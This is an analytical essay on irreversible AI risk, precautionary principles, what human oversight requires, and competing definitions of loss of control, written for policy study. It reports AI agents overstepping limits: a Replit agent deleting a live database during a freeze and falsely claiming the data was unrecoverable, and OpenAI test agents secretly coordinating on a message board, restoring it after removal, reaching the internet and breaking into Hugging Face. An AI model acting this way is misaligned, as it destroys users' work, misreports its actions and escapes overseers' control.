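The problem is harder for a regulator because the company running the trial may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. Both sides learn as the technology grows and as time passes, but the company learns at least as much as the regulator. The company is also more willing to take risks, either because it does not bear the full harm or because it receives an outsized share of the gains. In this model, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in.

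A cap works better than a fixed pace because it leaves the company free to go slower. A company with an appetite for risk would hold back only to keep its options open in case bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would still have reason to enforce later. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower growth can buy time to develop remedies, such as safety research or new laws. However, the proof assumes that the regulator has an initial probability that the technology is harmful and knows how much good or harm it would do at every scale, and regulators of frontier models have neither.

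*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also recommends gradual adoption. In its model, society learns about the risk of misuse over time, and it is typically best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Surprisingly, if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption. A more productive system offers larger gains, but it would also do more damage if the danger were discovered too late.

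*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that flexibility is an advantage in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

### Repeated exposure to ruin

The two-period example involves a single decision. Developers release new models every few months, so a society may face a similar risk many times. If each year carries a probability p of an irreversible disaster, the chance of avoiding one for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 90 per cent.

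Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call such losses "ruin", a term from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing to win it back. Mathematicians describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. People keep accepting risks of ruin because each one may look reasonable by itself. A one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin seems negligible, but a society that took it every day would have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a century.

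Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking such risks is certain to be ruined eventually. This is true if the risk stays constant, but not if it falls quickly enough. If a yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance of never suffering ruin is about 98 per cent. Their argument is therefore a reason not to accept a constant risk indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to reject a brief risk that people are steadily reducing.

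The same formula applies to ordinary incidents, but the consequences differ. A company with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious data leak also has a 63 per cent chance of at least one within a century. It can pay for each leak and carry on, so over a long period the average yearly cost of leaks is a good guide to what it should spend on prevention.

### Averages and compensation

Averages are a poor guide when ruin is possible. An investment fund might grow by 5 per cent in a good year but have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything. On average it grows by almost 4 per cent a year, and after a century the average outcome is about 48 times the original sum. But 63 per cent of such funds will have nothing left, and the average is high only because the other 37 per cent have grown more than 130-fold. An investor who spreads money across a thousand independent funds can expect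 something close to the average, but a society has only one future and cannot spread its risk in this way.

Spreading risk also works badly when losses are connected. Taleb and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, which happen separately, so no single day could plausibly account for 99 per cent of a year's total. But in a tightly connected system, one event can outweigh all the others combined, and past data may give no warning. Before the 2008 financial crash, decades of stability had reassured people who relied on historical statistics, while banks were becoming more dependent on one another. Companies that build their services on the same AI model could be connected in a similar way, because a flaw in the model would reach all of them together.

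When a harm exceeds what the responsible company can pay, the company cannot fully compensate the victims, and the prospect of paying damages deters it too little. Suppose, in the worked example, that the operator cannot withdraw the system and has only 30 to pay damages, so the public bears the other 120. For the operator, deploying now is worth 10 + 9 − 3 = 16, which is better than the 9 it could get by waiting. For society as a whole, deploying now is still worth only 4. Making the operator liable for every dollar would not change its decision, because it could not pay more than 30. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers could cover.

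### The dispute over precaution

Laws and treaties already give irreversible harm special weight. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein separates two principles that such texts often conflate. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst case if it would be catastrophic.

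In the worked example, the best course is worth 19 with a reliable means of withdrawal and 9 without one. The operator should therefore pay up to 10 for such a means, and wait if it costs more. Under this approach, the operator weighs the cost of a precaution against its value and still counts the benefits of deployment.

The right precaution also depends on what happens if nobody acts. With climate change, emissions continue by default, so Sunstein warns against a policy of "wait and learn" and describes the alternative as "act, then learn". A developer deciding whether to release a new model is in the opposite position, because a model held back now can still be released later. Once thousands of companies depend on the model, the situation looks more like the climate case, because waiting allows their dependence to deepen.

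Taleb and colleagues defend a much stricter rule. They would forbid any action suspected of risking severe harm to the public as a whole unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and they place the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. They limit the rule to harm that could spread through an entire system and end in ruin, and leave ordinary risks to cost-benefit analysis. They reason that ruin is permanent, so its harm is effectively infinite, and any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. They also argue that a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because evidence of ruin would arrive too late to be useful.

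The point about evidence is strong, because it explains why the absence of an AI catastrophe so far cannot settle how likely one is. The argument from infinite harm is weaker, because it can apply to both sides of a decision. Suppose that releasing a model has a small chance of causing ruin, and that withholding it has a small chance of leaving humanity without a defence against a deadly pandemic. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, so the calculation cannot rank them. Taleb and colleagues reply to a related worry that nature's own risks are practically zero, since life has survived billions of years of natural variation, but that record offers no reassurance about a pathogen that somebody designed.

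The strict rule also makes the decision depend entirely on how people classify a technology, because once they decide that it threatens ruin, no benefit can count in its favour. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in this class and treat harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited, though many readers would do the opposite. Applying the rule to AI would raise the same problem, because a customer-service chatbot and an agent that can break into computers may run on the same model.

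Critics of strong precaution also point out that delay causes losses. In the worked example, an operator who could have withdrawn the system loses 10 by waiting and gains nothing. Some of these losses are irreversible too. If a diagnostic model would save lives, patients it could have saved will die during a year of further testing. Sunstein makes a similar point about a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska, and the OECD notes that both a policy's costs and the benefits it forgoes may be irreversible. Precaution can also create lock-in. For example, a licensing scheme that left two companies in control of all frontier models might be very hard to dismantle.

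Irreversibility alone does not show that immediate action is worthwhile. Sunstein cites a 2000 estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that postponing cuts in greenhouse gases by ten years would cost very little, although he adds that this view has been losing support. How much a delay would lose or gain is a factual question that has to be answered for each decision.

For most uses of AI, the option approach is easier to defend than a ban because it takes irreversible harm seriously without ignoring the benefits. However, it requires an estimate of the probability of harm. In the example, someone who puts that probability at 2 per cent should deploy even without a means of withdrawal, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent should wait. Both are reasoning correctly, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show whose estimate is better. The case for strict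 precaution is strongest where one outcome could ruin a whole society, and even there the useful comparison is between the chance of ruin if people go ahead and the chance if they hold back.

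## What human oversight is and what counts as losing it

In the worked example, a reliable way to withdraw a harmful system was worth up to $10 million to its operator. An off switch alone is worth much less, because human oversight needs four things: information about what the system is doing, the judgement to recognise that it is harmful, the authority to stop it, and the means to intervene before the loss occurs.

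Oversight can fail when any one of its four parts fails. If each part worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, overseers would stop about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) of harmful actions. Making one part perfect would raise that figure only to 73 per cent, and if one part never worked, it would fall to zero.

The steps also take time. An alert might take 5 minutes to arrive. An engineer might need 10 minutes to understand it, 20 to reach a manager who can authorise a shutdown, and 5 to cut off the agent's access. Forty minutes is fast enough if the agent is slowly overspending an advertising budget, but not if it can delete a database in seconds. For actions that fast, people need to either check them beforehand or be able to reverse them.

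### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers all four parts, though unevenly. It will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

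Overseers get their authority mainly from Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

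These duties mostly concern design. A provider can supply every tool on the list even if the customer's staff are too busy to use them. The article requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to act.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, and nobody controls whether they win a fair lottery, because they cannot win it reliably. The definition applies to companies and governments as well as to individuals.

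One of the four requirements for control in this sense is the ability to set goals and change them later. The government that dismissed its benefits officials in the lock-in example had lost this ability, even though its payments were still correct.

Human oversight also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Each round must include a measurement of what the last intervention changed, and the decision-maker needs a good enough model of the surroundings to predict what the next intervention will do.

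The loop also needs enough capacity to deal with disturbances. Chin and colleagues take this idea from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who called it "requisite variety". A heating system with a complete loop will still fail if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or the thermostat checks the temperature too rarely. Only capacity the system will use in practice counts. If a company's staff are allowed to shut down an agent but never would, because sales would stop, the company has less capacity than its procedures suggest.

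Finally, the goals of the parts must align with the goals of the whole. A delivery company cannot steer its trucks from head office, so it sets routes and pays bonuses to get drivers, who have goals of their own, to do what the company needs.

Sensing, deciding and intervening correspond closely to information, judgement and the means to intervene. An overseer who lacks authority has fewer responses available, so a lack of authority counts as a lack of capacity. The account also covers overload, which Article 14 does not mention. Five people who can supervise ten agents may be unable to supervise ten thousand, even if every agent has a stop button. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence generated by AI, which lose some control even though no AI system gains any.

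This definition is so broad that it is hard to use for separating catastrophic risks from ordinary ones. According to the paper, AI has long had the potential to cause people to lose control in this sense. For example, a shop that misses a sales target because of a faulty chatbot has lost a little control over its business. The paper therefore calls for specifying who is in control and at what level, since a failure at a low level need not spread upwards.

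Chin and colleagues also hold that people can stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems involved. This seems right as long as the systems' goals stay aligned with people's own. But without oversight, people might not find out that the goals had diverged until they stopped getting what they wanted.

### Why a person in the loop may oversee nothing

Companies often say that there is a human "in the loop", meaning that a system cannot act until somebody approves the action. Suppose a refund agent proposes 2,400 payments a day and one clerk must approve each of them. If it takes two minutes to read a case properly, the clerk can check at most 240 in an eight-hour day and must either approve the rest unread or leave them unpaid. If the clerk approves them unread, the records will still show a human approval for every payment.

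More time would help, but people also tend to trust automated output too readily, which is known as automation bias. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts. In aviation and monitoring work, people have missed problems that an automated system failed to flag, and have followed its advice when it was wrong. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

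The experiment involved low-stakes data labelling, and Bengio and colleagues note that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The finding about effort is still worrying for companies, because reviewers can usually approve with one click but have to explain an objection.

Relying on a system can also weaken the skill needed to check it. The same survey cites a study of doctors who had used AI for three months to help find tumours. They then found growths in about 22 per cent of examinations without AI, compared with 28 per cent before. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other factors may have contributed. An overseer is also a poor check on a system if their judgement moves towards its output. Another study found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards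 those the model suggested.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Human Factors* in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects both experts and novices, occurs in teams, and cannot be prevented by training or instructions. If so, the second person who confirms a face match may add less protection than intended. Their review predates today's AI models, and more recent work cited by Bengio and colleagues offers somewhat more reason for hope. It suggests that making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract mental shortcuts, such as anchoring on the first suggestion they see.

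Ben Green, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some tell officials to keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the weakest of these rules by having somebody sign off on whatever the software recommends. Green objects that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies then make faulty software look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes from the agency and the vendor to the official who signed.

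Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The burden of proof does belong with the agency, though the evidence applies better to some tasks than to others. Many of the systems Green discusses make predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and an official has no obvious way to tell which predictions are wrong. It is much easier to see that an agent should not be deleting a customer database, so an overseer of actions like that is more likely to have trouble reacting in time than judging whether the action is wrong.

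### Passive and active loss

People can lose oversight without any resistance from the system. The House of Lords Library called this passive loss in a briefing for a debate in January 2026, drawing on the previous year's edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Decisions may become too opaque, complex or fast for people to follow, people may trust the system too much, or competition may push companies to automate more than they can properly supervise. In active loss, the system undermines people's control, for instance by disabling a monitor or concealing what it has done. It may do so because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

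The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers may reverse a passive loss, but it will do little against a system that sends every reviewer a false report. The two kinds can also combine, since a system can more easily evade people who have stopped paying attention.

Neither kind of loss tells us whether the system is behaving badly. Loss of oversight and uncontrolled behaviour can each occur without the other:

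| | System stays within its bounds | Uncontrolled behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight in place** | A refund agent pays only valid claims, and a clerk has time to read and block each payment. | The agent starts paying invalid claims. A supervisor receives a clear alert and has a working stop button, but finishes another task first. |
| **Oversight lost** | An agent balances a power grid correctly, but in too many steps, and too quickly, for engineers to follow or interrupt. | An agent copies itself to outside computers, and nobody can find all the copies or shut them down. |

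Oversight is an ability, so a supervisor who finishes another task before responding to an alert has failed to use it but still has it. The line between failing to use oversight and losing it is not sharp, because supervisors who ignore every alert for a year will probably forget how to interpret one, and so lose the ability without anyone deciding to give it up.

The power grid example would not appear in an incident log because nothing has gone wrong, but the engineers have lost the ability to catch the first serious error. A company that counts only incidents could therefore lose oversight while still having a perfect safety record.

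### How five sources define loss of control

"Loss of control" is usually narrower than loss of oversight. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a system, and stricter definitions add that they have no clear way to regain that ability. If the grid engineers could still shut the agent down over the course of a day, they would have lost oversight of its decisions but not control in this sense.

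The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by expert groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this definition, the loss does not have to be lasting or harm anyone. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

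The *International AI Safety Report* sets a stricter test, but words it in two ways that are not equivalent. Its executive summary describes AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", while the chapter on the subject says that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose a rogue agent is running in every data centre of a large cloud company, and everyone knows that shutting them all down would stop it. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly, so the case fits the chapter's wording better than the summary's. If instead nobody knows how to stop the agent until an engineer finds a cheap fix a day later, the case fits the summary's wording for that day but never fits the chapter's.

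In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases where it would be "impossible", because they call for different preparation. He argues that if regaining control would be impossible, society must invest in resilience beforehand to limit what an AI system could attack.

The phrase "anyone's control" also excludes hijacking from the Report's definition. If a criminal takes over a company's agent, the company loses control of it, but the criminal has control. The Code refers to "humans", which leaves it unclear whether hijacking counts.

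In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition includes the possible harm and centres on failed oversight, whereas the Code refers to the ability to direct, modify and shut down an AI and does not mention seeing or judging what it does.

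*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system diverges so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer respond effectively. The executive summary says the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes", while the introduction says the operator can't return the system to "a previous safe state". These wordings differ when harm is irreversible. If a medical agent gives a patient a fatal dose, a nurse can return the system to a safe state by switching it off, but nobody can reverse the outcome.

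The broadest definition of a loss-of-control scenario comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists seven kinds of conduct, any one of which is enough. They include acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, and subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The last is behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". If that phrase qualifies only the last item, as the grammar suggests, the definition also covers harmless errors, such as a chatbot answering in English when its user asked for French.

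### The deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with an AI agent from Replit that writes and runs programs from plain-English requests. By his account, he had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that he could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

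Lemkin had the authority to stop the agent and had already ordered the freeze. He recognised the problem as soon as he saw it. But his information came late and was partly false, and he could not intervene in time because the freeze was an instruction the agent could disregard rather than a technical block. He had no effective oversight of that one command. He still had oversight of the agent as a whole, since he could see what it had done, stop using it and repair the damage.

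Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use this case in *The Loss of Control Playbook* to compare the Code with the *International AI Safety Report*. A literal reading of the Code covers it, because Lemkin could not reliably direct the model. The Report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues made this comparison with the wording of the 2025 edition, but the result is the same under both versions in the 2026 edition. The other definitions divide as well:

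| Definition | Must control be hard to regain? | Must serious harm be possible? | Does the deleted database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samwald and colleagues, EU Code | No | Not in the definition, but systemic risks must have a significant impact | Yes, if read literally |
| Bengio and colleagues, summary | Yes, with no clear path | No | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, chapter | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No | No |
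| Somani and colleagues, RAND | No | Yes, potentially catastrophic | Probably not |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, both wordings | Yes, the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert | No | Probably not, since Lemkin restored the data |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Only for the last of the seven kinds of conduct | Yes |

So a claim that loss of control "has already happened" can be true under the bill's definition and false under that of the *International AI Safety Report*. The report judges that current systems lack the capabilities for the scenarios it describes, but it draws on evidence published before December 2025 and so does not cover the incidents of 2026.

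Stix and colleagues think the literal reading of the Code is too broad. They make the same point about a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They argue that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A lost database or an unwanted purchase would hardly do that. This argument is persuasive because a definition should fit the category that contains it. Their other argument, that researchers who describe loss of control in concrete terms always describe something much worse, depends on the review behind their taxonomy.

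### Apollo Research's three grades

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning passages that describe in detail how an outcome came about or argue in detail how an AI system could cause it. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of the definitions of loss of control in the Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus (a statement of research priorities). Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. For six, the researchers found a published estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the other six they made their own rough calculation.

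Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

The researchers wanted to place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a harm affects and how badly. Persistence here is how hard it is both to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt the process it has already started. It does not include how hard the damage is to repair.

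They used economic cost to measure both, on a logarithmic scale that gives 0 to a cost of $1 and 100 to a cost of $550 trillion:

Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 million scores about 41, and a loss of $1.4 billion scores about 62. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points.

The taxonomy has three grades:

| Grade | Description | Boundary | Scenarios plotted |
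|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | Between about $1.4 billion and existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

One of the bounded scenarios shows why the middle grade is useful. An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, though the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. This fits both the Code's definition and the Report's, since people could not direct the system and had no clear way to regain control, but the harm is far less than extinction.

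The lower boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They chose it over the $100 million threshold that the same assessment used for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Their 12 scenarios cannot show whether this was the better choice, because even the least expensive would cost about $30 billion, so a boundary at $100 million or $20 billion would have sorted them all the same way.

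Stix and colleagues found no scenario below $1.4 billion and infer that "loss of control" does not refer to smaller events, including any that had occurred when they wrote. The inference is weak because they selected works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people writing about future dangers have little reason to describe a lost database. The gap therefore shows what these writers worry about, but it is much weaker evidence of how lawmakers or engineers should use the term.

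A more serious weakness is that each scenario has only one cost estimate, which is used to score both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and all 12 lie on a diagonal line. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two properties are not always equivalent but consider them close enough for these scenarios, noting that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more. That supports using cost as a rough guide when comparing events of the same kind, but a high cost does not show that an event was hard to stop.

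Two invented cases illustrate the problem. Suppose an agent spreads copies of itself across the internet and nobody can remove them all, but keeping them in check costs only $5 million a year. This harm is about as persistent as a harm can be, yet its total cost would take 280 years to reach $1.4 billion. Until then, the event would count as a deviation, the grade for harms that are easy to contain. Suppose another agent crashes a payment system, causing $50 billion in losses before engineers restore it. That event would have a persistence score of about 73, even though people interrupted it within hours.

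Measuring by cost also leaves out passive loss that has not yet caused damage, so the agent that runs a power grid correctly but incomprehensibly has no place on the graph. Stix and colleagues excluded the gradual disempowerment of humanity from their review because it was too uncertain to estimate, but they warn that loss of control may happen gradually, making it hard to say when control was lost. They also suggest that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, which is a good reason to record incidents like the deleted database even if they do not count as loss of control.

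## How AI systems come to act outside anyone's control, and the cases so far

The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database could do so because his freeze on changes was an instruction with no technical block behind it. Safety engineers can find such gaps before an accident with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. Safety-critical industries have used it for years. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI.

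The method treats safety as a control loop. A controller, such as an operator or a management team, gives a command. A mechanism carries it out, the process changes, and sensors report the change to the controller. An accident happens when the process leaves its safe limits and the loop fails to bring it back.

Analysts using older methods mostly look for the part that broke, but those using STPA also look for accidents in which every part worked as designed. For example, if a monitor is designed to send its alert after 30 minutes and an agent finishes a harmful job in five, the alert comes too late for anyone to stop the job, even though nothing has broken.

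The analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, and then draws the control loops. Next comes a list of unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it, because it does harm in the circumstances, because it comes at the wrong time, or because it ends too soon or lasts too long. To explain how control could fail, the analyst then asks four questions:

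- **Command:** did the controller decide wrongly, or fail to decide?
- **Feedback:** was the controller's information missing, false or late?
- **Execution:** did the command fail to reach the system or take effect?
- **Process:** did the system leave its safe limits even though the command took effect?

### Five causes of uncontrolled behaviour

Misalignment can begin with the goal a system is given, because developers train a model by rewarding results they can measure, and these may differ from the results they want. In a boat-racing game, an agent kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Such training also makes human feedback less reliable, because the people judging the system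 become less able to tell when it is wrong.

Misalignment can also arise when the reward is right but the model learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and its behaviour during training looked perfect. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

A plain malfunction is a failure of execution and involves no conflict over goals. Suppose a faulty script gives an agent the wrong folder name, and the agent deletes a company's live files instead of its temporary ones. The agent did what its user wanted as far as its information allowed, so checking the script would help but retraining the agent would not. Malfunctions can occur anywhere in the loop, including in safeguards, such as a stop button with a loose wire.

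Several agents can also cause harm together when each would be harmless alone. For example, a purchasing agent might reorder goods whenever stock falls below 100 units, while a warehouse agent sends back anything above 80. Each follows its rule, and the company keeps paying for deliveries and returns. Agents that exchange messages can also pass discoveries and goals to each other. Barrett and colleagues have not yet extended their framework to systems with many agents, so it is least developed for the kind of failure behind the largest case of 2026.

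Giving an agent more permissions than its task needs increases the damage it can do if it misbehaves, though it does not cause the misbehaviour. A refund agent needs only to read one order and repay no more than the order's price. If it has the finance department's password, an error or misaligned goal can affect the whole account. Bengio and colleagues describe three relevant features of an agent's surroundings: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the agent can use to affect the world, and what it has authority to do. They add that companies may be reluctant to restrict these when doing so is costly or slow.

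An AI agent can act too quickly for people to oversee it, even when every alert and every order is correct, because it can take hundreds of steps while an engineer reads one message.

### One coding agent, four questions

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The company is a generic one, reconstructed from public documents. It restricts where some agents can run, monitors their work automatically, and normally requires a person to review code before it enters the company's systems. The researchers asked what could go wrong with all these safeguards in place.

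If a company replaces the model behind an AI agent with a more capable one but keeps the safeguards it chose for the old model, somebody should order tighter limits. In the published frameworks, the researchers found a named role with authority to widen an agent's deployment, but none with authority to narrow it, and no named person in charge of pausing or restricting the agent. Companies may well have such people and not say so, but in a company without one, the order to tighten the limits might never come.

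Feedback is the next weak point. Public sources suggest a monitoring delay of about 30 minutes, so an agent that makes one change a minute will have made about 30 before anyone learns of the first. Human auditors look closely at only a minority of cases, and reviewers judge each change separately. A hundred changes that each relax a minor check could all pass review, even though no reviewer would have approved them together.

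Even when a manager sees the problem and orders a halt, the halt fails if it closes the agent's current session but leaves its scheduled jobs running, or if it reaches only nine out of ten copies of the agent.

Finally, the process itself may go wrong. For example, an agent told to make a failing program pass its tests might edit the tests. The agent received the command and acted on it, but the program is as faulty as before. If the company judges the agent's work by those same tests, the feedback it gets is now false as well.

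This kind of analysis yields specific requirements. Carlucci and colleagues derive a rule from the mismatch between old safeguards and a new model: safeguards must always match or exceed what the deployed model can do. The company could then require a new review before each change of model.

The researchers considered estimating a probability but did not, because there is no established way to break loss of control into measurable steps and there are no catastrophic precedents. They acknowledge that other analysts might draw the control loops differently. STPA can identify where a misaligned action would get through, but finding out whether the model is likely to take one requires testing the model.

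### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises with the help of a researcher from Redwood Research, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

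The agents were taking a hacking test in which each had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

The problems had begun two months earlier, during training, when an agent left a message for others in a shared software store on 12 May. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July the agents' activity disabled the store, and OpenAI opened a security investigation, but the leaders handling it did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. The company rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July, the day the rebuild was completed, agents had restored both the message board and their internet access.

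METR estimates that about 1,200 agents then used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

The agents were trying to get a better test score. OpenAI stresses that they were looking for solutions to copy, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to work out how the automatic scorer operated. Most already had the right code, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, says the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or even unauthorised,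 before they went ahead.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had rewarded them. In that respect the case fits the usual account of misalignment, in which developers unintentionally reward behaviour they don't want.

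Interaction among the agents made things considerably worse. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to provide information to the others. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had judged the next step to be unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

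Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, eight days after the attack began and 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

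The attack had mostly stopped by 13 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, and METR could not establish why so many ended at the same time. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the model mainly responsible.

The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

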